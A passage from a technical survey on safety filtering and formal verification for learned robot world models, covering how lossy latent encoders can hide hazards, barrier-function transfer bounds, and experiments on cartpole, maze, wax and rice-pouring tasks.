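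Contact is especially hard to evaluate on decoded predictions. In *RoboWorld* (2026), generated scenes are typically stable until the robot touches something, after which the object may disintegrate or change shape. The images are therefore least reliable when the detector has to judge contact. *RoboWorld* scores its videos with a vision-language model, which tends to be more lenient than human judges. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) uses a vision-language model to discard driving videos in which objects disappear or deform. Discarding videos is reasonable when producing training data, but discarding a prediction during planning leaves the plan without a safety label, and a cautious filter would have to treat that plan as unsafe.

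Engineers can train a decoder afterwards for a world model that lacks one, but its output may omit details the predicate depends on. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) did this for three frozen encoders on scenes of a robot arm. Two of the decoders recovered the broad layout but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects, and increasing their depth from 12 to 24 layers did not remove the errors. The third preserved the gripper, mug and plate more closely. *MEND* (2026) found that a small part of the latent state can carry a disproportionate share of the prediction error, so a prediction can have a good average score across the whole picture and still be wrong in the few pixels between a gripper and a glass.

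### A convincing picture of the wrong future

Even a perfect decoder and detector can't correct errors in the predicted dynamics. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, gave eleven video world models up to two seconds of recorded driving and had each generate 16 versions of the next six seconds. They measured quantities such as the gap to the car ahead in the generated clips and in the real recording. If a model's clips had the same distribution as real outcomes, the true value would fall outside the range of all 16 in $2/17$, or 11.8 percent, of cases. Across 200 recordings, it fell outside that range in 28 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model. In one case, which Liu and colleagues picked to illustrate the failure, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 clips, so even a flawless detector would have found no braking in them.

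When checking plans, missing a failure matters more than missing harmless variations. *StressDream* (2026) reports that ordinary generation often misses possible failures. It therefore steers the video model toward a failure described in words and checks whether this produces a plausible clip.

Liu and colleagues also show how to separate the sources of error. Before measuring the real recording, they passed it through the world model's own encoder and decoder, so that real and generated clips had the same artifacts. The same idea works for a safety detector. Errors on real frames come from the detector itself, additional errors on reconstructed frames come from encoding and decoding, and any further increase on imagined frames comes from the dynamics. For two of the eleven models, the measuring software could not read some quantities reliably even from reconstructions, which involve no prediction.

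### Decoding into events instead of pixels

The world model in *EV-WM* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) predicts the features that a pretrained image network would compute from a future camera image, without generating the image itself. A second network turns these features, together with the task and the planned actions, into named events and quantities: whether an object has moved, whether it is near the gripper or on its target, whether a drawer is open, and how far away the goal is. A person can read this list, and the method does not need generated images that look real to a detector trained on photos.

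The labels come from the simulator. "On target", for example, starts out as a threshold on distance:

$$\ell^{\text{on}}_t = \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert p_{\text{object}}(t) - p_{\text{target}}(t)\rVert < \tau\big].$$

Wang and colleagues judged overall success with the benchmark's own test because geometric labels can be too permissive. A wine bottle counts as on the rack only if it is inside the right region and touches the rack, so a bottle hovering there doesn't qualify.

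The planner scores each candidate action sequence by its predicted events and by a cost computed from the imagined features. In a point maze with random targets, this raised success from 90 to 94 percent, but only after tuning. Cutting the weight on the feature cost to a tenth, which made the events count for relatively more, lowered success to 84 percent.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, strong offline scores did not guarantee success in execution. The event scorer reached an AUC of 0.994, meaning it ranked a successful example above an unsuccessful one 99.4 percent of the time. In 200 offline comparisons, the planner's action sequence scored higher than the demonstrated one 89.5 percent of the time. But when the simulated robot carried out the sequences, the planner's choices succeeded in 75 of 100 trials and the demonstrations in 87. This is what one would expect if the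 planner tends to select sequences that score well because of prediction errors. A cautious version, which replaced the demonstration only when the predicted improvement was large enough, succeeded in 88 trials, a gain over the demonstrations too small to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues note that real robots would need another source of event labels.

### Images that a verifier can bound

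None of these methods proves anything about all the pictures a system might encounter. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, obtain such a proof by reversing the direction. Their Deterministic World Model generates a camera image from a physical state $x$, such as a car's distance and speed. It replaces the camera in front of an image-based controller $\pi$, while known equations $F$ supply the motion:

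$$x_{t+1} = F\big(x_t,\ \pi(G(x_t))\big).$$

The predicate is still defined on physical coordinates, for example that the distance to the car ahead never drops below zero, so nobody has to detect a collision in a generated image. The verifier starts with a box of possible states and computes a range for every pixel the generator $G$ could produce, then a range for the controller's action, and finally a box that contains every possible next state. If no box over the whole run includes a collision, every run of this substitute system from the starting box is collision-free.

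Earlier work used a generator $G(x, \zeta)$, where the additional random vector $\zeta$ helps produce varied images. The literature calls $\zeta$ a latent variable, but it is unrelated to the latent state of a world model. The verifier must cover the full range of $\zeta$, so even a single exact car state gives a set of images, and therefore a range of braking commands and next positions. These ranges widen at every step. Splitting the starting box into smaller boxes doesn't shrink the range of $\zeta$, and because $\zeta$ has no physical meaning, there is no physical reason to exclude any of its values. Without $\zeta$, each state gives one image, so the set of images shrinks with the box.

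Geng and colleagues measured the effect on the robustness value, which measures how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Across four simulated systems, the computed range of this value was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a random-input generator. For balancing a pole, the mean width of the range fell from 0.963 to 0.014. Training also gave more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action and penalized images that changed the action. The model therefore approximates the camera well for that controller, but it may poorly reproduce background that a person or another detector would need.

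Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that one image per state leaves out real variation such as lighting and weather. They restore a few inputs, each with a physical meaning and a stated range, so that a proof covers a definite set of conditions. For a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle, they divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. They verified 4,677, found unsafe runs in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of which they had not yet analyzed. Their procedure also resolved every cell of a grayscale version that used an older random-input generator, where an earlier verifier had left 38 percent unresolved. Proofs are therefore still possible with random inputs, though they take more computation.

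Both proofs apply to the system with generated images. Geng and colleagues found that runs of their substitute braking system differed from runs with the original simulated camera by an average of 4.45 percent of the state range, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) use no learned generator. They cut an image into parts, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and compute how each part rotates and shifts with the physical state. This gives sound bounds on every pixel, but someone must first specify how each object's appearance depends on the state, which is feasible for a pendulum on a plain background but much harder for a street.

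## When can no classifier on the latent state be right?

A probe on the latent state and a detector on decoded images both depend on the latent state alone. If a safe and an unsafe physical state map to the same latent state $z$, any label for $z$ is wrong for one of them. More data or a larger classifier can't change this, because every function of $z$ gives both states the same label. Randomizing the label doesn't help either. A detector that outputs "unsafe" at $z$ with probability $q$ raises a false alarm on the safe state with probability $q$ and misses the hazard on the unsafe one with probability $1-q$, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

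Filters that judge actions have the same problem. In their maze study, Mootz and colleagues call a fiber contaminated for an action if the action is hazardous from one state in the fiber and safe from another. A safety value computed on predicted latent states depends only on the current latent state and the action, so for a given action it is the same for every state in the fiber.

### What the sensors miss and what the encoder drops

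In physical state $x$, the sensors record an observation $o(x)$, which the encoder $e$ maps to the latent state $E(x) = e(o(x))$. If $o(x) = o(x')$, then $E(x) = E(x')$ for every encoder $e$, so a better encoder can't recover information that is missing from the observation. The same argument applies to an encoder that reads several past frames, provided that $x$ includes the recent past.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, give two examples of information missing from the observation. In the first, a robot must lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheats, but a color camera does not record temperature. The remedy is another sensor, such as a thermal camera. In the second, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. Here, whether a fiber is a problem depends on the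 proposition. The camera shows a spill once it has happened, so "spilled" can have a correct label on every fiber, but "will spill if tilted further" can't, because the full and the empty bottle look the same.

The maze images show the block, so if the latent state lacks the block's position, the encoder dropped it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) describes one way this happens in models trained to predict their own future latent states. The prediction objective does not reward the encoder for keeping a feature that is nearly random from one step to the next, such as a warning light that comes on without notice, even if the feature is visible and important for the task.

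### A hazard that leaves no trace

Two states that share a latent state now may produce different latent states later, so a monitor with memory might tell them apart. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which this is impossible. It has two coordinates:

$$\dot x_1 = a + c\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = b\,x_1 - \lambda\,x_2.$$

The dot means rate of change, $a$ is the action, and $b$, $c$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The encoder keeps only the first coordinate, $z = x_1$, so a fiber contains all states with the same $x_1$, whatever their $x_2$. True safety is

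$$h(x) = 1 - x_1 - k\,x_2,$$

with $k > 0$, and a state is safe if $h(x) \ge 0$.

Losing the hidden coordinate $x_2$ is serious when $c = 0$ and $\lambda < 0$, because $x_2$ then grows without affecting $z$. If $c \neq 0$, $x_2$ affects how $z$ moves, and a monitor can recover it as $x_2 = (\dot z - a)/c$, although a small $c$ amplifies measurement noise. If $\lambda > 0$, $x_2$ settles by itself and stays bounded as long as $x_1$ does.

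Suppose two runs of that case, with no action, both start at $x_1 = 0$. The latent state is zero throughout both. In the first run, $x_2$ stays at zero, so $h = 1$ forever. In the second, $x_2$ starts at 0.1. With $\lambda = -1$ and $k = 0.5$, true safety is then $h = 1 - 0.05\,e^{t}$, which falls below zero at about $t = 3$ and reaches $-6.4$ at $t = 5$.

A certificate is a score $B(z)$ that never exceeds the true safety of any reachable state in the fiber:

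$$B(z) \le \inf\{h(x) : x \in E^{-1}(z),\ x \text{ reachable}\}.$$

In this system the right-hand side is $-\infty$, so no certificate exists. Mootz and colleagues identify three conditions behind this result: the hidden direction can't be inferred from the latent state, it is unstable, and true safety falls without limit along the reachable part of the fiber. The third alone rules out a certificate. Under the first two, a bounded set of starting states can lead to such a fiber while $z$ stays the same. The theorem proves that such systems exist, but many lossy encoders don't meet its conditions.

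A runtime monitor that uses only latent states and actions can't distinguish the two runs, because they have identical histories of both. Checking the model's predictions doesn't help, since the latent model $\dot z = a$ is exactly right. The filter of Cao and Bansal, for example, becomes more cautious when predicted latent states differ from newly encoded ones, but in this system they never differ. To distinguish the runs, engineers would have to change the encoder or give the monitor information that bypasses it.

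A certificate becomes possible again if the hidden coordinate can do only limited damage. Mootz and colleagues replace the safety function with

$$h(x) = 1 - x_1 - k\tanh(x_2).$$

Since $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, $x_2$ can lower safety by at most $k$. The score $B(z) = 1 - z - k$ is therefore a valid certificate, even though $x_2$ is still hidden and unstable. But it is conservative. With $k = 0.5$, it certifies states only up to $x_1 = 0.5$, so it does not certify the safe state $x_1 = 0.8$, $x_2 = 0$.

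### The transfer bound

A latent barrier function is a score $B(z)$ that a controller keeps from becoming negative. The controller chooses actions for which the latent model predicts

$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\alpha B,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. As $B$ approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero too, so under the model's predictions $B$ never crosses zero.

The real latent state may move differently. Suppose its rate of change differs from the model's prediction by at most $\eta$, and $B$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance in the latent space. The error can then lower $dB/dt$ by at most $M\eta$:

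$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\alpha B - M\eta.$$

The right-hand side is zero at $B = -M\eta/\alpha$, so a run that starts at or above this level never falls below it. The model-error margin is $\sigma = M\eta/\alpha$.

This bounds the score, but the physical state could be anywhere in the fiber. To bound true safety, choose a reachable reference state $x_z$ in each fiber. The fiber defect is the most by which true safety can fall below that of the reference state:

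$$\Delta(z) = \sup\{h(x_z) - h(x) : x \in E^{-1}(z),\ x \text{ reachable}\}.$$

It is zero if all reachable states in the fiber are equally safe. The designer must also ensure that the barrier does not overstate the safety of the reference state, so that $B(z) \le h(x_z)$. For every state $x$ along the run, with $z = E(x)$, it follows that

$$h(x) \ge h(x_z) - \Delta(z) \ge B(z) - \Delta(z) \ge -(\sigma + \bar\Delta),$$

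where $\bar\Delta$ is the largest fiber defect over all reachable fibers.

The bound is negative whenever either margin is positive, so by itself it doesn't show that the robot is safe. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\bar\Delta = 0.2$, it allows $h = -0.3$. To guarantee safety, the designer subtracts both margins from the barrier and makes the controller enforce $B - 0.3$ instead. Model error can push $B - 0.3$ down to $-0.1$, so $B$ stays at or above 0.2 and $h \ge 0.2 - 0.2 = 0$. The robot has to start inside this smaller region, and the designer has to check again that the controller can satisfy the barrier condition there.

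Mootz and colleagues illustrate the fiber defect on the two-coordinate system with the original safety function, no action, and $b = 1$, $c = 0$, $k = 0.5$. The runs start at $x_1 = 0.5$ with $x_2$ between $-0.5$ and 0.8. The latent model is exact, and the barrier $B = 1 - z$ stays at 0.5 in every run. For $\lambda = 0.8$, the hidden coordinate $x_2$ never exceeds 0.8. The fiber defect, measured from the reference $x_2 = 0$, is then 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. For $\lambda = 0.5$, $x_2$ can approach 1 and the worst true safety is zero. For $\lambda = 0.25$, the worst true safety is $-0.5$.

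The model-error part of the bound comes from Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. They analyze a smaller latent system to prove properties of a large one. They define the latent safe set as the latent states to which no unsafe physical state maps, so a single unsafe state excludes its entire fiber. Their safety theorem requires the whole region $B \ge -\sigma$ to lie inside this set. The theorem is valid for lossy encoders, but it accounts for differences within a fiber only through this requirement, with no separate term that engineers could measure. In the impossibility example, every fiber contains an unsafe state, so the latent safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

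Lutkus and colleagues also show how to build in the model-error margin. Two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart. A hand-designed encoder reduces their joint state from six numbers to three, two for the relative position and one for the controlled vehicle's heading. An unmodeled disturbance can change the relative position at a speed of up to 1. With $M = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the margin is 0.5, so the barrier enforces a distance of 5. In simulation, the controlled vehicle reached its goal without breaking the 4.5-unit limit, even though the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together. The fiber defect is zero because safety depends only on the relative position. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from camera images to future work.

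*From Points to Sets* (2026) extends latent barriers to robots that don't know their exact physical state. It encodes the set of possible states and uses the worst score in the encoded set. A simulated quadrotor carrying a suspended load passed through a gate without collision in all five attempts, compared with one of five when the method scored a single state. More accurate sensing shrinks the set of possible states, but it doesn't change which physical states a fixed encoder maps to the same latent state.

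### Detectability

Whether the fiber defect stays finite depends largely on how the hidden part of the state evolves. A system is detectable from a measurement if every part of the state that can't be determined from that measurement decays to zero on its own. This is weaker than observability, which requires that the measurements determine the whole state. For nonlinear systems, *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) quotes a definition by Eduardo Sontag and Yuan Wang, which requires the state to eventually become small if the measured outputs are small.

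Safety needs only part of this. A hidden direction may grow as long as true safety does not depend on it. For linear systems with a linear encoder and a safety function of the form $h(x) = w^\top x + \text{constant}$, Mootz and colleagues prove a nearly exact criterion. If $h$ doesn't depend on any hidden growing direction, the fiber defect is finite and every barrier that meets the conditions above transfers to the physical system. If $h$ does depend on one, no continuous certificate exists. To see why, take a run $x(t)$ and add or subtract a small displacement $d(t)$ along the hidden growing direction. All three runs have the same latent states and actions, and a certificate would have to satisfy

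$$B(z(t)) \le h(x(t)) - |w^\top d(t)|.$$

The last term grows without limit, while $B$ stays bounded on the bounded set of latent states that the run visits. The theorem assumes that the visible part of the state and the set of starting states are bounded, and that no hidden mode lies on the border between growth and decay. The impossibility half also assumes that there is a run along which $h$ does not rise without limit, and that this run has room around its starting state. Engineers can check the criterion with linear algebra before they train a controller.

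For nonlinear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Suppose the hidden coordinates start within distance $V_0$ of zero, differences between them shrink at rate $\lambda$ or faster, and the rest of the system pushes them away from zero at a speed of at most $\kappa$. They then stay within $V_0 + \kappa/\lambda$ of zero. If $h$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance along a fiber,

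$$\bar\Delta \le 2K\left(V_0 + \frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\right).$$

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee detectability. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that a controller can stabilize a linear system from the latent state if and only if the encoder preserves every unstable direction (one that does not decay). They also construct linear systems for which a standard JEPA training objective reaches its minimum while the encoder drops all the unstable directions. The remaining stable coordinates evolve independently of the dropped ones, so the model predicts them perfectly. These coordinates alone can also satisfy the term in the objective that stops the encoder from mapping everything to one point.

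Toso and colleagues add a loss that makes the model reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. This pushes the encoder to keep information about whatever the actions can influence, but it may still discard hazards that the robot's actions don't affect. The basic world model for the maze was trained with this loss, and its latent state still left out the block.

*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) proves for linear systems that predicting latent states further ahead doesn't solve the problem, but reconstructing the full physical state over a long enough horizon does. In a simulation of a nonlinear flexible arm with one unstable direction, a controller built on latent prediction alone let the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. With the reconstruction loss, the arm returned upright.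 The theory assumes access to the full physical state during training.

### The cartpole experiments

Mootz and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track. The track ends 2 meters to either side of the center, so they defined safety as $h = 1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position in meters. Their first encoder kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on these two numbers and the applied force, so two runs with the same initial pole state had identical latent histories. One cart started at rest in the center and left the track after 9.0 seconds. The other started at 1.5 meters, moving at 0.5 meters per second, and left the track at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. No certificate exists for this encoder because a cart can roll arbitrarily far while the pole stays upright.

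They also trained encoders that compress the four state variables into two numbers. Thirty plain encoders used only losses for predicting the latent motion and imitating an expert controller, and another thirty had an additional loss that made the cart's position linearly readable from the latent state. One plain encoder's controller let the cart leave the track, so the last three rows of the table exclude that encoder. An encoder has a "usable region" if its barrier can exceed the sum of the two estimated margins.

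| | Plain encoders | With cart-position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reading the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Model-error margin, mean | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Both groups imitated the expert equally well. Choosing encoders by model error would not have identified the better group, whose error was slightly higher on average (1.29 against 0.96, with overlapping ranges). The two groups' estimated fiber defects did not overlap. The count of 29 depends on $\alpha$, which was 4 here. With $\alpha = 1$, the model-error margin is four times as large, and only three of the 30 encoders had a usable region. No plain encoder had one at any of the four values of $\alpha$ tested.

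Of the 60 controllers, 59 kept the cart on the track, so these counts show where the bound is informative, not which controllers behave safely. The margins are estimated from sampled runs, so they don't certify any encoder. In the excluded plain encoder's failed run, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier was still 0.26.

### Assumptions and the cost of computing the defect

The transfer bound applies to deterministic systems in continuous time, with a smooth encoder that depends only on the current state and a controller that uses only the latent state. Many world models have encoders with memory or discrete codes, and Mootz and colleagues leave those cases open. The impossibility theorem requires a direction that is exactly hidden. If some information about it leaks into $z$, a monitor may be able to recover it over time, but the paper does not determine how long this takes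 or how sensitive it is to noise when the leak is small.

For an image encoder, computing the fiber defect requires the true safety function, the set of reachable states and all the physical states that produce a given latent vector. The safety function may have no formula, as with spilled candy. Finding the physical states requires inverting both the neural network and the camera. According to *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023), the set of inputs that produce a given set of outputs is in general unbounded for a deep network, so enclosing it in a box is useless. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) computes outer bounds on such sets, but its method works poorly for complicated shapes in high dimensions.

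*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports better scaling with an algorithm that finds sets inside the true preimage. Such a set can show that a fiber mixes safe and unsafe states, but it can't rule this out, because the worst state may lie outside it. Bounding the fiber defect requires a set that contains the whole preimage. Inverting the network also gives a set of images, many of which no camera would record, so engineers would still need a model of which physical states produce which images.

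The defect can't be measured directly from recorded data either, because an image encoder typically assigns every recorded image its own latent vector, so two recorded states almost never share a fiber. If the safety function is a yes-or-no label, the defect also jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, which makes it useless for ranking encoders. For the maze, Mootz and colleagues therefore grouped similar latent states and actions and counted how many safe transitions shared a group with a hazardous one.

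## How much safety information do trained world models keep?

Kim and colleagues studied missing sensor information on a real robot arm, using the hot wax and the opaque bottle described above. In their maze study, Mootz and colleagues measured how much information an encoder dropped from images that plainly showed the hazard.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

An estimation gap exists when the robot's observations don't reveal whether it is violating a constraint now. A prediction gap exists when the observations reveal a violation once it has happened, but not early enough to prevent it.

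In the wax task, which has an estimation gap, the temperature limit was 72°C and an infrared camera supplied the labels. The main controller never moved the pan, so only the safety filter could prevent overheating. A filter whose world model received color and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one with only color images lifted it in 3 of 20.

On average, the color-only filter switched to its backup policy while the wax was still below the limit, but that policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. The world model had not learned that lifting prevents overheating. When the team gave it the actions from a recorded safe lift, it predicted a violation.

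In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but the color camera shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. A safety filter that used only color images learned to stop inside the region, so the camera never showed a burnt vehicle, even though the vehicle overheated. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle out in time.

In the bottle task, which has a prediction gap, spilling more than five grains of rice counted as a failure. The team ran 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, and recorded the spill probability that the world model predicted for each short sequence of actions. The color-only model predicted a probability below 20 percent for more than half of the sequences that caused a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

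### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation $X$ reveals about the current safety label $Y$. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures what remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1. The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute directly, so the team trained a linear probe on the encoded observation to output a probability $Q(Y \mid X)$. The probe's average log loss, $-\mathbb{E}[\log Q(Y \mid X)]$, can't be smaller than $H(Y \mid X)$. Using it instead therefore gives a lower bound:

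$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log Q(Y \mid X)].$$

Balanced accuracy, in the last row of the table, is the average of the accuracy on safe examples and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

| | Wax, color | Wax, infrared | Rice, color | Rice, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.962 | 0.221 |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.687 |

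For wax, the color image gives an accuracy of 0.87 but removes only about a fifth of the uncertainty. When hazards are rare, a detector that always answers "safe" has high accuracy but removes no uncertainty. Similarly, the color-only world model was right 83 percent of the time when predicting wax outcomes 16 steps ahead, but always predicting "safe" would have been right about 90 percent of the time, because only about 10 percent of outcomes were unsafe.

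For rice, the color image scores 0.962 because the statistic concerns the current label, and a spill is easy to see once it has happened. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a prediction gap. The gap barely showed even in a test of 16-step predictions, where the color-only model had an F1 of 0.988 and the model with touch had 0.991. It was clear only in the cases where the two models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in 75 percent of those.

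A low score doesn't show whether the sensor, the encoder or the linear probe is at fault. The probe also uses only the encoding of a single observation, whereas the world model's latent state can accumulate evidence over time.

### Better behavior at the price of caution

Kim and colleagues then trained a third wax model that received only color images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too, so the robot needs no infrared camera in operation. The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the information estimate for its color images was still only 0.15. The model had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still couldn't detect precisely when the wax was about to overheat. An infrared brightness of 0.75 counted as failure, and the filter intervened at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter that received infrared images. Its timing also varied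 almost three times as much.

For the rice task, the team left the world models unchanged and used conformal prediction to set stricter thresholds, aiming to allow at most 12 percent of spills. With a full bottle, the color-only filter and the filter with touch each allowed 14 percent of pours. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60 percent and the color-only filter 18 percent. Since the color-only filter couldn't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, it could prevent most spills only by blocking most pours.

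### Counting safe actions that share a cell with a hazard

Mootz and colleagues group similar situations in the maze by sorting the latent states into 100 clusters and the actions into nine bins by their combined push. Each pairing of a cluster with a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous transition.

Suppose a filter must give one decision for each whole cell, and cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ hazardous transitions. To accept no recorded hazard, it must refuse every cell with $b_j > 0$, including all the safe transitions there, so the share of safe transitions it refuses is at least

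$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j>0} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Refusing exactly those cells achieves this minimum, which completes the proof. For example, if three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 safe transitions and the last two also contain hazards, the overlap is 50 percent. The overlap is the same whether the second cell contains one hazard or twenty.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels with the same planner. The first design trains a classifier on the planner's latent state and leaves the world model unchanged. The second adds label prediction to the world model's own training, and the filter uses the latent state that results. The third trains a separate encoder on safety labels and uses it only for the filter. This encoder outputs 20 numbers, compared with 192 in the other two designs. The team set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 percent of hazards.

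They also built 600 pairs of scenes to test directly whether each latent state kept information about the block. The scenes in each pair have the same ball position, velocity, goal and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

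| | Planner's latent state | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's latent state was almost identical in the two scenes of each pair. The filter built on that state refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. All three filters accepted about the same share of hazards overall, but the first two accepted far more of the hazards that only the block causes. Those hazards are a small part of the total (at most about one in eight, judging by the percentages), so a filter can miss many of them and still meet an overall target.

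Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 percent with it hitting the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut these figures to 6 and 1 percent. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, but they often stopped the ball before it reached the goal.

The overlap depends on the number of clusters used to divide the latent space. With 200 clusters instead of 100, it fell to 0.84–0.86 for the planner's latent state, 0.78–0.81 for the jointly trained one and 0.37 for the separate encoder. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every setting tested, but the absolute values mean little on their own. Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of missing information. A classifier given the true positions of the ball and block, which contain all the relevant information,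 still refused 26 percent of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. The scene pairs are stronger evidence because only the block differs between the two scenes in each pair.

All these results come from one maze and one type of world model, and the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder were each trained only once, so the results don't show that adding labels to a world model's training generally fails. The team also reports results for only one label loss weight, which was one.

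### Why training can drop a visible object

Most world models have no explicit training target for safety, so whether the latent state keeps information about a hazard depends on whether that information helps with the task the model is trained on.

For models that predict their own next latent state, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, describe this selection mathematically. Let $S$ be a set of features of the scene and $Y_t(S)$ their values at time $t$. Among the sets that fit the latent state's capacity, ideal training selects one that maximizes

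$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

the information that the features' present values give about their own next values. A traffic light that changes at random is hard to predict, which counts against keeping it. But if its color determines whether a cyclist will stop, and the latent state includes the cyclist, the light may be worth keeping.

Levy and colleagues tested this using a model with only three numbers in its latent state. The images it received contained a random light and two pictures, one of which was replaced at each step. The more often the light determined which picture was replaced, the more accurately a probe could read the light from the latent state. In another test, two pairs of pictures competed for space in the latent state. Making one pair more predictable weakened the representation of the other, even though the other pair's behavior hadn't changed. A world model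 could therefore lose information about a hazard because something unrelated in the scene became easier to predict.

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* tested a random cue, a small patch in the corner of the image, that determined the correct action but helped predict nothing else. A linear probe on a prediction-trained latent state read the patch with 51 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Enlarging the latent state from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised this only to 56 percent. When the model also learned to predict rewards that depended on the patch, accuracy rose to 77 percent with 2 percent of the transitions labeled and to 100 percent with 5 percent labeled. Adding labels may have helped much less in the maze because the ball's position and velocity already explain many of the hazard labels there, whereas the patch alone determined the reward in this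 experiment.

The maze's block stays still during an episode, so its position is perfectly predictable and the prediction loss alone should favor keeping it. A more likely cause is the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues, which in this model replaces the usual term that keeps latent states spread out. Much about the pushes can be inferred from the ball's position and velocity, which the encoder receives as numbers, and a block that the ball doesn't touch adds no information about them. The model could therefore do well on both losses without using the image of the block.

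Experiments on simple games support this explanation. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on synthetic games and used neural-network probes to recover each object's state. The table gives the probes' error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The player, which corresponds to the robot, controls both bats in Pong and must jump over a cactus in Dino.

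| Encoder | Pong ball | Pong bats | Pong score | Dino cactus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.833 |
| Prediction with a spread-out latent space | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.769 |
| Prediction with action reconstruction | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.434 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.011 |

In Pong, prediction with a spread-out latent space kept information about the slowly changing score but lost the ball, while action reconstruction kept only the bats. The untrained encoder held most of the information about the ball, so training removed it. Lack of space can't explain the loss, since the latent state had 192 numbers and the game had only six state variables besides velocities. Tuning the prediction method recovered most of the information about the ball (error 0.163), but in Dino it left the error for the cactus at 0.990.

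These losses of information did not show up in the training loss. In Dino, for example, the probe's error for the dinosaur itself fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1. MotionJEPA avoids the problem by also training the latent states to predict an encoding of the difference between consecutive images, which makes information about anything that moves useful for prediction. But its error for the cactus still rose from 0.011 on encoded images to 0.243 on states imagined five steps ahead.

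*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) found that what a model keeps depends on its training objective. On images with several dots, a model trained to predict latent states kept only the stationary dot, one trained to reconstruct actions kept the dot that the actions controlled, and one trained to reconstruct images kept both.

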